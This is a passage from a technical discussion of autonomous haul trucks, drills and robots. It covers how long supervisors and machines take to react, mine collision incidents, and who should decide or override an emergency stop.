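A working radio link adds little to the total. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured an average of 47 ms, over 1,000 samples, for a command to reach a remotely driven vehicle and a reply to return. A vehicle at 30 km/h moves about 0.2 m during the one-way delay, which is half of that time. In *Trajectory Guidance* (2024), a remote operator's emergency stop button took effect after about 70 ms, in which a vehicle at 40 km/h moves 0.8 m. A supervisor who relies on a camera also waits for the system to encode, send and decode the picture. *End-to-End Teleoperated Driving Video Transmission Under 6G with AI and Blockchain* counts this video delay separately from the network's round trip.

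A broken link matters far more. Malm and colleagues explain that a machine must stop once an interruption exceeds a set limit, which is 500 ms in the European standard for crane controls. An autonomous machine may be able to drive safely without contact for longer, depending on how well it navigates and detects objects and on whether there is traffic or people in the area. Each site has to set the limit through a risk assessment.

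For a human-in-the-loop stop, that limit belongs in T. In the worst case, the link fails just as the supervisor presses the button, and the truck begins to stop only when the permitted silence runs out. At 40 km/h, the truck travels 5.6 m during a limit of 0.5 s and 56 m during a limit of 5 s, which is nearly the whole detection range in the example. Someone who enters the average radio delay instead will conclude that the supervisor has time, even though a link failure could leave none.

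Designers may want to set a low maximum response time so that the truck can go faster. Malm and colleagues point out that exceeding the maximum has to trigger a predefined reaction, typically a protective stop. If the maximum is too low, the truck will make hard stops often, which wears it out.

### How long people take to respond

*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) divides a person's response into noticing the movement, deciding whether it is dangerous and moving a hand to the stop button. The paper covers industrial robots, whose programmers often have to work within reach of the arm.

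In a Japanese experiment, people pressed a button to make a robot rise, but it came towards them instead. They took an average of 0.53 s to stop it, and the average plus two standard deviations, a rough measure of a slow response, was 1.42 s. According to the fuller account of the experiment, *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987), there were only 11 subjects, and they stopped the robot by releasing the button they were already holding. A shorter paper describes them pressing a stop button. If the fuller account is right, the times don't include reaching for a stop button.

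These times must have varied widely, because the standard deviation, about 0.45 s, is almost as large as the average. If they followed a lognormal curve, a lopsided shape that often fits reaction times, about one response in 25 would have taken longer than 1.42 s.

People respond faster when they know what is coming. Helander and colleagues told nine men to hit a button whenever a robot arm overshot its target, and let them practise first. They took about 0.40 s when the arm moved at 15 cm/s and 0.25 s at 45 cm/s, probably because the faster overshoot was easier to see. The hand movement is a small part of the total. In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, Collins (1989) timed only the reach from a touch pad to the stop button on a handheld controller and found averages of 0.11 to 0.17 s, depending on the button's size and position. At 40 km/h,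 choosing the best button over the worst would shorten the stopping distance by less than a metre.

Driving gives a better idea of how someone in a manned vehicle might respond. The human factors website Visual Expert cites a study in which drivers took a median of 1.1 s and a 95th percentile of 1.6 s to press the brakes for an obstacle. It cautions that the researchers inferred these times by asking drivers to go back and point out where they had first seen the obstacle.

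The closest match to a supervisor's job is a farming study, *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines* (Ezeagba, 2025). In it, 25 people supervised a simulated autonomous sprayer while searching the internet for answers to farming questions. They took about 2.5 s on average to acknowledge a warning by clicking a button. Among the 16 participants with usable eye-tracking data, the eyes moved towards the warning within half a second on average, so most of the response time was spent taking in the warning and clicking.

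| Task | Typical response | Slow response | Distance covered at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a robot that moves unexpectedly | 0.53 s (mean) | 1.42 s (mean plus two standard deviations) | 6 to 16 m |
| Braking for an obstacle while driving | 1.1 s (median) | 1.6 s (95th percentile) | 12 to 18 m |
| Acknowledging an alert during other work | 2.5 s (mean) | 3.7 s (mean plus two standard deviations) | 28 to 41 m |

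The 3.7 s value is the highest among the experiment's conditions and is based on treating the thesis's unlabelled "±" figures as standard deviations. Ezeagba checked for outliers using a limit of two standard deviations and may therefore have excluded some of the slowest responses.

A site should use slow response times in its calculation, because if it uses the median, the person will be too late half the time. In the worked example, 2.1 s would be enough for a slow driver to brake, but the average sprayer supervisor would still be acknowledging the alert.

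None of those supervisors had to decide whether to stop anything, so 5 s is a reasonable allowance for a busy supervisor who must make that decision. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) reports that a reading task slowed remote drivers by an average of 5.3 s. Resuming driving is harder than pressing a stop button, but the result suggests that 5 s is not too long to allow for someone who is distracted.

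Working conditions can lengthen the response time further. In *A study of human performance*, Beauchamp (1989) found that a robot moved further before people reacted when their task was demanding, the light was very dim or the movement began at the edge of their vision. Someone repairing a pump beside a haul road at night may face all three conditions.

People also hesitate before stopping a machine. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes workshops in which dancers improvised with robot arms while another person watched each robot with a hand over its stop button. In one video, the dancer drew both arms in, perhaps to guard against the robot. The button holder pressed the button nine seconds later, when the robot came close to the dancer's thigh. She had worried about interrupting a dance that was going well, and afterwards she was not sure she had pressed the button properly. This is one event,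 and the danger may not have been obvious at first. But reaction-time experiments mostly leave out this kind of doubt, because subjects are told to stop the robot and lose nothing by doing so.

A person needs enough time to stop the machine, but having enough time does not guarantee that they will stop it. In Helander and colleagues' model, a person gets hurt either because the response comes too late or because the operator decides that there is no hazard, and the time budget covers only the first case.

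### Reconstructing the water cart collision

The autonomous truck and the water cart collided on 16 August 2014, according to the incident summary that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reproduce. WorkSafe WA attributes the truck's failure to stop to its speed of about 40 km/h and its response time. The regulator's report does not give the distance at which the truck detected the water cart, the delay before its brakes acted, how hard it braked or how fast the water cart was going. Without those figures, nobody outside the investigation can calculate the actual time budget, but assumed values give an idea of the distances.

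With the delay and braking rate from the worked example, the truck needed about 36 m to stop. The oncoming water cart needed 43 m if it was also travelling at 40 km/h and its driver took 1.1 s to react and braked equally hard. If they were approaching head-on, both vehicles had to start responding while they were still about 80 m apart, so the truck could have detected the water cart at about 72 m, twice its own stopping distance, and still have hit it.

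The truck responded to the water cart automatically and was still too late. Even without the missing figures, we can conclude that a supervisor who learned of the danger from the same detection would have responded later than the truck did.

The extra delay would also have made the impact worse. Suppose the truck had detected a stationary water cart 30 m ahead. If it had braked by itself after 0.5 s, it would have hit the cart at 18 km/h, with about a fifth of its original kinetic energy. If it had waited 2.5 s for a supervisor, it would have travelled 33 m before its brakes acted and hit the cart at the full 40 km/h.

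A person could have prevented the collision only by acting on an earlier sign, such as the truck's assigned route in the control system or on the water cart's display. WorkSafe WA does not give the time between either sign and the impact, so the driver may have had three seconds' notice or thirty. Checking the new route against the water cart's position before releasing the truck would not have required anyone to react quickly.

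Another water cart collision, in March 2016, shows why the detection range should be the distance at which the truck can detect something at that spot, rather than the sensor's rated range. The water cart's driver drove onto an active haul road, saw an autonomous truck on the display, judged that there was room and kept going. The truck was approaching from the water cart's offside, which impaired its view. It braked when the water cart came into view, but its wheels locked and the two vehicles collided. A ramp or an earth bank can also hide another vehicle until it is close, even if it is within the sensor's rated range.

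A delay of a fraction of a second can turn a near miss into a collision. On a night shift in June 2019, a water cart driver misread an autonomous truck's position on the display, entered an intersection in the truck's path and stopped 3 m from it. The summary doesn't include any speeds, but if the cart was travelling at 40 km/h, braking 0.3 s later would have used up the gap.

### Lower speed, longer range and separation

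Slowing down is the quickest remedy because it shortens the braking distance and the truck takes longer to cover the remaining distance. With a 60 m range and braking at 2 m/s², the time budget is 2.6 s at 40 km/h, 5.1 s at 30 km/h and 9.4 s at 20 km/h. Malm and colleagues also recommend slowing down when the sensors' range is too short for the machine's speed.

People may lose some of the time gained from a slower machine by standing closer to it. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment in which subjects chose the closest distance to an approaching robot arm that they considered safe. The median was 1.3 cm when the arm moved at 14 cm/s and 19.5 cm at 46 cm/s. The arm would cover those distances in 0.09 s and 0.42 s, so the subjects left themselves less time with the slow arm. They were students in a laboratory, and Helander and Karwan doubt that such experiments capture real working behaviour.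 Even so, a mine that lowers its speed limit should keep the minimum distance between people and trucks unchanged.

Extending the detection range gives the supervisor more time without slowing the trucks. To give a supervisor 5 s at 40 km/h, the truck in the example would have to detect a stationary object at 92 m instead of 60 m. Equipment outside the truck can also provide the extra range. Roadside sensors can cover a blind corner, and a control system that tracks every vehicle's position can spot a conflict before the vehicles detect each other, provided that the positions are accurate and the link is working.

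Sometimes a person can detect the danger from farther away than the machine's sensors can. A field worker who sees the truck coming from 150 m away has a time budget of 10.7 s to press a handheld stop button, four times as long as the truck's sensors would allow. The advantage disappears if the worker is facing the other way, so the button can supplement the automatic stop but is a poor substitute for it.

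Separating people from the machines allows a stop to begin before anyone is near one. Malm and colleagues describe an arrangement in which gates or light curtains detect a person entering an area, and every autonomous machine there stops. The system also reserves a neighbouring area for the person as a buffer. A truck that stops automatically from 40 km/h needs 6.1 s, during which a walker covers about 10 m, so the formula puts the gate at least that far from the haul road. If a supervisor takes 5 s to approve the stop, the distance rises to about 18 m.

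For a light vehicle entering at 40 km/h, the corresponding distances are 67 m and 123 m, and there may not be that much room beside a working pit. A boom gate that opens only after the trucks have stopped needs much less space, because the driver waits outside for as long as the supervisor takes.

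## Deciding whether a person or the machine makes the stopping decision

When the time budget is shorter than a person's response time, the machine has to make the stopping decision. Many hazards develop more slowly, and for those a site has to weigh what a person's judgement would add against the harm the delay could do. It has to weigh each hazard separately, because the right arrangement for a person in a truck's path may be wrong for a rock on the road.

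### The cost of a needless stop and of a missed one

Suppose a sensor reports something in front of a truck, and the probability that it is a real danger is p. A needless stop costs C, mostly in lost production and wear. Failing to stop for a real danger causes a loss of L. Stopping then has an expected cost of (1−p)C, and carrying on has an expected cost of pL. Stopping is the cheaper choice when pL is greater than (1−p)C, which is the same as

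p > C/(C + L)

The rule ignores the cost of a justified stop, which is tiny compared with L when someone's life is at stake.

North American Mining gives averages from the US National Safety Council that can be used for L: $42,000 for an injury that needs medical attention and $1.39 million for a death. If a needless stop costs $200, a truck should stop for a potentially fatal danger when the probability of that danger is above about 1 in 7,000. The threshold is about 1 in 200 for an injury and about 1 in 26 for $5,000 of damage to the truck.

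The threshold for a death stays low even if the estimate of C is badly wrong. At $2,000 per stop, it is about 1 in 700. The council's figures include only financial costs, so adding a value for the life itself would lower the threshold further.

A truck that follows this rule will make many nuisance stops, which are automatic stops made when there is no real danger. Of the stops it makes right at the 1 in 7,000 threshold, only one in 7,000 would prevent a death. Each is worth its $200, but the stops also affect how people treat the system. Mining Technology warns of "alert fatigue", in which false alerts lead workers to ignore a warning system or even disable it. A site should include that risk in C. Better sensors are the best remedy, because they reduce needless stops without slowing the truck's response to real danger.

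Stopping can also be dangerous. In February 2016, an autonomous truck lost traction on a freshly watered road near an excavator, according to an incident summary reproduced by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues. It returned to its lane for about 45 m. When it left the lane again, the control system triggered a stop. The truck braked heavily, slid about 20 m and came to rest 4 m outside its planned lane. No other vehicle was nearby.

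If a hard stop on a wet ramp has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a fatal collision, that risk adds $1,390 to C and raises the threshold for stopping for a potentially fatal danger from 1 in 7,000 to about 1 in 900. The truck should still stop for most reports of a person ahead, but slowing down early and braking gently matter more on a wet road.

### When a person's answer is worth waiting for

A supervisor who looks at the camera picture may see that the object is only a cloud of dust and save a needless stop. But if the danger is real, the supervisor may answer too late or wrongly. Call the share of needless stops that the supervisor would prevent r, and the share of real dangers in which asking the supervisor leads to an accident q. Waiting saves r(1−p)C on average and costs qpL, so it is worthwhile only if

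q < r(1−p)C/(pL)

Suppose an alert has a 10% chance of being real and a supervisor would prevent 90% of needless stops. With the costs above, asking the supervisor is worthwhile only if they fail in few enough of the real cases. The limit is almost a third for $5,000 of damage, about 4% for an injury, and about 0.12%, or 1 in 860, for a death.

Very few people could meet that last limit under time pressure. Even if the supervisor is given the average response time plus two standard deviations, about 2 to 4 responses in 100 will be late. Letting a truck keep driving while it waits for an answer is therefore a poor arrangement wherever a person could be in its path, unless the supervisor has much more time than a slow response takes.

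However, q falls if the truck slows down while the supervisor looks. Under a veto arrangement, the truck is already stopping, so only a wrong cancellation leads to an accident.

Some evidence favours letting people veto an action over requiring their consent. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a simulation of reactor operators dealing with a burst tube in a steam generator. In it, Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki compared automation that waited for approval, automation that allowed a limited time for a veto, and automation that acted and then informed the operators. The veto arrangement had the shortest expected completion time, while acting and then informing was best for the operators' mental workload. The simulation covered valve operations, so it doesn't show how many dangers a supervisor in a mine would miss, but it suggests that asking for approval takes longer without reducing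 the workload.

Laboratory experiments on who should switch automation on have had mixed results. In one that Inagaki cites, people managed resources more efficiently when they could choose when to hand over a tracking task. In others, leaving the choice to people worked less well when the workload changed abruptly, and tired people were less likely to use the automation when they should have. A supervisor with little happening on screen and plenty of time is in a situation more like the first experiment, while one facing a sudden conflict at the end of a night shift is closer to the others.

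### Inagaki's analysis of aborted take-offs

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, studied a stopping decision in which the time left to decide runs out quickly. An aircraft is accelerating along the runway when an alert indicates that an engine has failed. Below a certain speed, called V1, the pilot should abort the take-off. At or above V1, the pilot should take off on the remaining engines and make an emergency landing.

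The rule is simple, but the pilot has only 1 or 2 seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to slow down. The alert may be false. A burst tyre or a bird strike can cause similar symptoms, and the pilot may hesitate. When Inagaki published the analysis in 2000, wrongly aborted take-offs were ending in runway overruns every year.

Inagaki compared the expected loss when the pilot decides after an alert with the expected loss when the computer does. Well below V1, the pilot should decide. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances. Inagaki proved that, within this model, the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot.

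A haul truck's closest equivalent to V1 is the last point from which it can still stop in time. In the earlier example of a truck that detects objects at 60 m, a person has 8.9 s at 20 km/h, so the truck can first ask a supervisor who needs 5 s. At 40 km/h the person has only 2.1 s, and the truck has to stop without asking. A supervisor may therefore have authority over the truck on a slow stretch of road and lose it on a fast one. A display needs to show clearly who has authority, or the supervisor may wait for a question that never comes or assume that the truck will act when it won't.

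The case for letting the machine decide when to stop is stronger for a truck than for an aircraft. A truck can usually stop at any point without endangering anyone, with the wet ramp as the main exception. Past V1, an aircraft may no longer have enough runway to stop, so stopping and continuing both carry serious risks.

Inagaki also found a fault in the wording of the alert. "Engine failure" means that the pilot should abort if the aircraft is below V1 and continue if it is above, so the pilot has to interpret the message with little time to do so. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reports an experiment in which a direct "Go" or "Abort" message worked better, though decisions were still less accurate than when authority could pass between pilot and computer. In a mine, the alert to a supervisor should likewise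 name the action, such as "Stop truck 14", but better wording can't replace an automatic stop when time is short.

Some combat aircraft already combine human and automatic authority. Inagaki describes a system that warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The computer doesn't intervene if the pilot pulls up hard, but if the pilot doesn't respond, it takes over and flies the aircraft clear.

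### Levels of Controllability

A supervisor can use spare time to respond to a hazard only if someone or something has noticed it. Marea de Koning, who studied the safety of off-road machines for a doctorate at Tampere University in Finland, proposes a way to combine awareness and time. In road vehicles, "controllability" has traditionally meant what a person can do to avoid harm. According to *Controllability and Driving Automation*, road vehicle safety standards use human intervention to classify risk, and applying the existing definitions to automated driving leads to very strict requirements.

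De Koning (2025), in *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery*, redefines controllability for autonomous off-road machines as the machine's ability to prevent harm through its own timely reactions together with the supervisor's intervention. Five Levels of Controllability combine the machine's awareness of the hazard, from full to none, with its degree of decision making, meaning how well it can respond, judged against human reaction times. The levels are meant to show designers where a hazard needs a person in the loop and where relying on one would demand more than the supervisor can manage.

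The two factors help explain why similar-looking accidents need different remedies. In the 2014 water cart collision, the truck detected the danger but had too little time to stop, so the remedy has to be a lower speed, an earlier warning or separation. If a machine does not detect a hazard, better brakes will not help, and either a person must notice the danger or the machine needs better information. If it detects the hazard and can stop in time, asking a supervisor adds delay and may bring very little benefit.

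A machine's awareness can also change during a shift. Dust may cover a sensor, or a road may move after the map was last updated. A site that assesses a hazard only once, with clean sensors and a correct map, could assign it the wrong level for much of the shift. De Koning has proposed a safety reasoning module to assess risks while the machine runs.

De Koning says the method's effectiveness in safety design is still an open question. For now, the method is most useful as a reminder to ask separately, for each hazard, whether the machine will detect it and whether the machine can act on it before a person could.

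### Warning a driver or braking for them

On a mixed site, the manned vehicle may also need help to stop. The mining industry sorts collision-avoidance measures into nine levels defined by an industry group, the Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table (EMESRT). Levels 1 to 6 are baseline controls that a mine needs before it adds the technology in levels 7 to 9. Level 7 alerts the driver to a danger, level 8 advises the driver what to do, and level 9 intervenes by controlling the vehicle.

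A level 7 device in the water cart could have alerted the driver to a nearby truck, and a level 8 device could have signalled the driver to brake. A level 9 device could have braked the cart automatically. Only level 9 removes the driver's reaction time, which would shorten the stopping distance by about 12 m at 40 km/h.

The supplier Hexagon recommends using levels 7 and 8 for at least six months to a year before adding level 9, according to North American Mining. This gives a mine time to learn how often the system is wrong before a wrong alert can stop a truck. But the mine relies on drivers to respond in the meantime, so it should keep the speed limits and separation that would protect them if they failed to respond.

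Demand for intervention seems to be growing. Arnoldi (2026) reports in *Tech company Hexagon launches autonomous vehicle intervention system at global scale* that Hexagon launched a new version of its vehicle intervention system worldwide in September 2026. Hexagon claims that the system extends automatic intervention to more situations in surface mining. A buyer should ask for collision rates at the same mine before and after it moved from level 8 to level 9, along with the number of needless interventions. Neither the launch claims nor the suppliers' statements in North American Mining include these figures.

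Mines may use part of any safety gain to raise production. A Hexagon adviser told North American Mining that level 9 could allow manned vehicles to drive faster in the autonomous zone or follow other vehicles more closely, and that some mines have already raised speed limits after installing collision-avoidance systems. Higher speeds and shorter gaps reduce the time budget, so a mine that makes both changes at once could be no safer than before.

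At the Northparkes mine in Australia, people drove underground loaders remotely while filling the bucket, and the loaders kept hitting the tunnel walls. At the operators' suggestion, the designers used the loaders' laser scanners to show on screen how close the walls were and to apply the brakes automatically when necessary. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that the display helped reduce damage. Since the display and the automatic brakes were introduced together, nobody can say how much each contributed.

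### What car research adds

The comparison is clearer in research on cars. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider a driver who hasn't braked although the car ahead is slowing sharply. For a warning to prevent the crash, the computer has to recognise the danger, recognise that the driver isn't braking, and get the driver to respond. If these events are independent, the chance of success is

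P(danger recognised) × P(lack of braking recognised) × P(driver responds to the warning)

The formula for automatic braking is the same, but without the last term, the probability that the driver responds to the warning in time. If the computer recognises 95% of dangers and 99% of failures to brake, automatic braking prevents about 94% of these crashes. If 80% of drivers respond to a warning in time, the warning prevents about 75%.

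In this model, automatic braking can never do worse than a warning, because multiplying by the probability that a driver responds cannot increase the result. The formula therefore doesn't show how large the benefit is, which depends on how many drivers respond. A site has to measure that with its own drivers, roads and alerts.

In the model, the computer is equally likely to falsely detect a danger whether it warns the driver or brakes on its own. A false warning annoys drivers and makes them trust the system less, while needless hard braking can get the car hit from behind.

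Waiting to collect more data before deciding can reduce both kinds of mistake. Automatic braking can wait until almost the last moment at which the machine can still stop, but a warning must come earlier because the driver needs time to react. A site that relies on warnings must therefore issue them on weaker evidence and accept more false ones. This is an argument for separate thresholds, with an early one for telling people about a possible danger and a later one for stopping.

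Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai tested warnings and automatic braking in a driving simulator. Warnings prevented fewer accidents because some drivers disregarded them. But the simulated computer made no errors, so the drivers never experienced automatic braking's main drawback, which is braking needlessly. The results therefore show the advantage of automatic braking under the conditions most favorable to it.

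The drivers readily accepted a computer that braked when they had failed to, but were less willing to accept one that blocked a lane change, although blocking the change prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do and resist one that prevents them from doing what they want. At a mine, a water cart driver may therefore welcome automatic braking at an intersection but try to get round a system that keeps the cart off the road.

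### When people see what the machine does not

An automatic stop that relies on a programmed boundary may not protect people if the boundary is wrong. On 27 May 2018, an autonomous drill at an open-pit mine in Western Australia crossed a line of cones into an area where people were operating a manned drill. Someone had updated the autonomous drill's boundary in the control system so that it could move to another part of its work area, but the new boundary was wrong. Workers nearby saw the autonomous drill behind the manned drill and called the control room operator, who stopped it about 15 m away. Nobody was hurt.

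The workers could see the cones and knew what they meant, but the drill lacked that information and was following a boundary that appeared valid. A better emergency brake would not have helped unless the drill had also detected the manned machine, and the drills' obstacle detection was not dependable. The same incident summaries include three collisions or near collisions between drill rigs.

The workers also had time, because drills move slowly. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues do not give this drill's speed, but at 2 km/h it would have taken 27 seconds to cover the last 15 m. A haul truck at 40 km/h covers 15 m in 1.4 seconds, which is too little time to call the control room. With a handheld stop button, the workers could also have stopped the drill without waiting for anyone to answer.

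Autonomous trucks at Jimblebar also received wrong information. Workers in light vehicles had to lock areas in the control system to keep the trucks out. When they forgot, or did not press the button properly, the trucks drove in. People made the errors both here and at the drill site, so their judgement is not automatically better than the machine's. A second person who can compare the plan with the ground is valuable because they are unlikely to make the same mistake.

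Distance makes this check much harder. In the 2019 dozer collision at Wilpinjong, an excavator had moved into the dozer's working lane, against the site's procedure. A trainee supervising three dozers from a remote station was looking for a fault on another dozer when the collision happened. The camera views from the dozer about to collide were in a small panel at the side. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues find it entirely understandable that the trainee missed these views, because people are poor at watching for rare events.

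Both incidents involved slow machines and a supervisor, but only the drill site had someone nearby who saw the danger and raised the alarm. A person's judgement works best as an extra way to stop the machine. If the machine must wait for that judgement before stopping for an obstacle, the dozer can keep moving because the trainee's attention is divided.

### Leaving avoidance to an informed worker

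Some researchers would leave more of the decision to people. Robots that slow down or stop whenever someone approaches interrupt the work, and workers may still be unsure what the robot will do next. In an experiment published in 2024, the robot instead kept working at its normal speed, while workers were shown where the danger was and left to keep out of the way.

Sixteen people each completed a task three times beside an industrial robot arm. They collected numbered sheets of paper and placed them on a table for the robot to inspect. In between, they did arithmetic nearby. Headsets coloured their view yellow when they were within the robot's reach, orange when they entered the space it was moving through, and red when contact was imminent. A sound also changed with their distance from the danger. The robot stopped only when someone entered the red zone.

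The average task took 60 seconds, and participants spent about 11 of them in the orange zone, where many robots would already have slowed down. Participants entered the red zone in 6 of the 48 tasks. Four people did this, two of them twice. Otherwise, nobody came closer than 60 cm. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they felt safe, though some found the display gave them too much information.

This is encouraging for slow robots, but the experiment tested only one arrangement. No comparison group worked beside a robot that slowed down for them, so the experiment can't show that informed workers were safer or more productive. The researchers had also removed sharp objects, and an observer stood by with a wireless emergency stop.

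The arm moved at an average of 0.25 m/s, so it took 2.4 s to cover 60 cm. A haul truck at 40 km/h travels 27 m in that time. A worker who misjudges the truck's path has no comparable chance to get out of the way, and would first have to notice a colour or a sound while driving over rough ground in the dark.

Even in this experiment, an automatic stop could override people's decisions, and in one task out of eight a participant got close enough to the robot to trigger it. Without it, the participants' safety would have depended on how quickly they moved away, or on the observer. The experiment supports giving workers better information and more freedom at a distance from the machine, with an automatic stop when they get close.

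### Who may override a stop

A site also has to decide who can reverse a stopping decision, whether a person or the machine made it. Letting more people stop a machine adds little risk apart from nuisance stops, but letting more people cancel a stop can undo the protection an automatic stop provides.

Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish hard protection, which a driver can't override, from soft protection, which a driver can. In their lane-change example, soft protection makes the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can still turn it by pushing harder. Soft protection prevents fewer accidents than hard protection when the driver is wrong, but it also does less harm when the computer is wrong. Letting a supervisor cancel a stop is a form of soft protection, and it suits cases where the supervisor can see something that the machine can't and has time to check.

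Overriding an autonomous truck can bring back an old error. At Jimblebar's dump points, manned trucks had sometimes tipped their loads while the signal light was red. Automation did not end this, because controllers still had to tip some loads remotely when a truck failed to complete its assignment, and they had to remember to check the lights first. Controllers would not need to make this check if the control system read the signal and blocked remote tips on red.

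European law is moving towards such limits. De Koning explains that the EU's new Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to be able to perform their safety functions on their own, even when a remote supervisor is giving them orders.

Authority also affects who gets the blame. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that it may be unwise to hold a person responsible for an accident just because they had full authority, if they had too little time to use it. If a mine requires a supervisor to approve every stop but the time budget is too short, the requirement makes the supervisor answerable for a collision that nobody in that job could have prevented. It does not keep people in control, though the mine may believe that it does.

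### Applying the procedure to common hazards

For each hazard, a site can work through the decision in this order:

1. Estimate C and L to find how probable the danger must be before a stop is justified.
2. Check whether the machine will be aware of the hazard, including when its map is wrong or a sensor is dirty.
3. Compare the time budget with a slow human response. If a person could be hurt and the time is too short, make the stop automatic.
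4. If there is time to ask, decide what the machine does when nobody answers.
5. Decide who may cancel the stop and what they must check first.

The results depend on the site's speeds, sensors and staff. The table uses the same example truck and a supervisor who needs 5 s. For the truck, the time available is what remains for a person after the truck's delay. For the drill and the robot arm, it is the time they take to cover the distance shown.

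| Hazard | Time available | Who decides to stop | Who may override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person or vehicle detected ahead of a truck at 40 km/h | 2.1 s | The machine | Nobody while the path is blocked |
| Unidentified object ahead of a truck at 20 km/h | 8.9 s | The supervisor, while the truck slows; the machine if there is no answer within 5 s | The supervisor, after checking the camera |
| New route that conflicts with a manned vehicle | Until the supervisor releases the route | The supervisor, with the truck held until the conflict is resolved | Nobody while the conflict remains |
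| Rain or overwatering on a ramp | Usually minutes | The supervisor, on reports from field workers; any field worker may also call a stop | The supervisor, after someone has inspected the ramp |
| Truck already sliding | A few seconds | The machine, which controls the braking | Nobody remotely |
| Drill moving at 2 km/h across a wrong boundary, 15 m from people | 27 s | Any field worker or the supervisor; the machine if it detects someone | The supervisor, after someone has checked the boundary on the ground |
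| Robot arm moving at 0.25 m/s, 60 cm from a worker | 2.4 s | The worker keeps clear; the machine stops if contact is imminent | Nobody while the worker is too close |

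## Designing the automatic stop and the restart

An automatic stop protects people only if the machine detects them while it still has room to stop, and then stays still until they are clear. The traffic layout matters as well as the sensors and brakes, because it determines how often the machine will need them.

### From gates to on-board sensors

Malm and colleagues explain that under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine design, designers should first remove a hazard by design, then add safeguards, and only then inform users about the remaining risk, so a warning sign can't make up for a missing safeguard. On a mixed site, separation therefore comes first, and the Department of Mines and Petroleum likewise advises mines to keep the autonomous fleet apart from manned operations where possible.

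A gate or light curtain has one simple task in a fixed place, so engineers can make it very dependable. After it has stopped the machines, a person has to check that the area is empty before resetting the system by hand. But every change to the layout requires laborious work on the gates. A mining tunnel can advance about 18 m a day, so a gate near the working face is soon in the wrong place.

Tracking everyone works better on a changing site. Traffic control follows each person and vehicle through tags or roadside sensors, lets only one of them into an intersection at a time, and slows or stops machines that get too close. Malm and colleagues outline a demonstration in which a worker enters an autonomous zone to do maintenance. The system detects the worker and alerts the machine, which slows down. It also sends the worker a warning that shows the machine's route and a safe place to go.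 From there, the worker clears the alert. Rather than rely only on the worker's confirmation, the system also uses tracking to check that nobody is still in danger.

Tracking misses anyone who has no tag and passes no roadside sensor. This is a serious limitation on farmland, where the public can generally enter the danger zones of driverless machines, according to KAN's *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025). KAN is the German commission in which employers, employees, government and accident insurers agree on positions about safety standards. A child who wanders into a field won't be carrying a tag, so the machine itself has to detect the child.

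On-board sensors go wherever the machine goes, but they can't detect what is round a corner or behind an earth bank. Most sites therefore need a combination of separation, tracking and on-board sensing. Traffic rules and signals also help, though Malm and colleagues don't consider them sufficient by themselves. For example, many industrial trucks project a blue spot on the floor ahead, which people can see from behind a corner.

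### Slow first, then stop

In the two-layer scheme described earlier, long-range sensors slow the machine and more dependable short-range ones stop it. Malm and colleagues suggest that the short-range sensors should meet performance level (PL) d, the second-highest of five grades for how dependably a control system protects people.

Suppose the truck from the earlier example has a long-range sensor that reaches 60 m and a PL d sensor that reaches only 10 m. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 2 m/s², the truck can stop within 10 m only if it is travelling at 19 km/h or less. If it is travelling at 40 km/h when the long-range sensor detects an object at 60 m, it will have slowed to 19 km/h by the time it is about 31 m from the object. It will then be slow enough to stop within the PL d sensor's range.

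If the long-range sensor misses the object, the truck will still be doing 40 km/h when the short-range sensor detects it. The truck will travel more than 5 m before its brakes act and will hit the object at 37 km/h. The short-range sensor is more dependable, but it reduces the impact speed by only 3 km/h, so the protection is only as good as the long-range sensor.

The site can close this gap by making the low speed the normal speed wherever people may be present. A dependable speed monitor would trigger a stop if the truck exceeded 19 km/h, and the truck could go faster only where gates or tracking showed that nobody was there. A 500 m stretch takes 95 s at 19 km/h, compared with 45 s at 40 km/h. If that delay is unacceptable, the mine has a good reason to pay for separation on that stretch.

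A safety function, such as stopping when a person is detected, depends on the control logic and brakes as well as the sensor. Malm and colleagues point out that the function can be no more dependable than its weakest part, so a PL d sensor connected to PL b brake controls gives at best a PL b stop.

### Why learned detectors are hard to certify

A light curtain detects when something breaks a beam. A camera that recognises people usually relies on machine learning, which means it learned what people look like from example pictures. It can work over longer distances and tell a person from a bush, but its maker has trouble proving how often it will miss someone.

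The performance level was designed to address faults in the safety system's components and software. To work it out, engineers estimate how often components fail dangerously and how many of those failures the system would catch. For software, they check that the developers followed prescribed methods rather than calculate a failure probability. But a camera with no broken components and software that runs exactly as written can still miss a person lying in long grass. For this reason, Kumar (2025), in *Ensuring Functional Safety and SOTIF for Autonomous Off-Highway Vehicles*, proposes using two methods together. Functional safety deals with system failures, while SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), a method adapted from road vehicles, deals with functions that work as built but are not good enough for the conditions.

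Defining the conditions in which an algorithm should work is difficult off-road. *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery in Unpredictable Terrain*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, explains that developers of road vehicles can define these conditions, for example by setting a minimum level of light. Off-road, there are so many combinations of terrain, weather, dust and vibration that the set of rules becomes unmanageable. Even a simple detector that finds trees by looking for cylinders works only in certain surroundings. With machine learning, the developer also has to justify the choice of training data.

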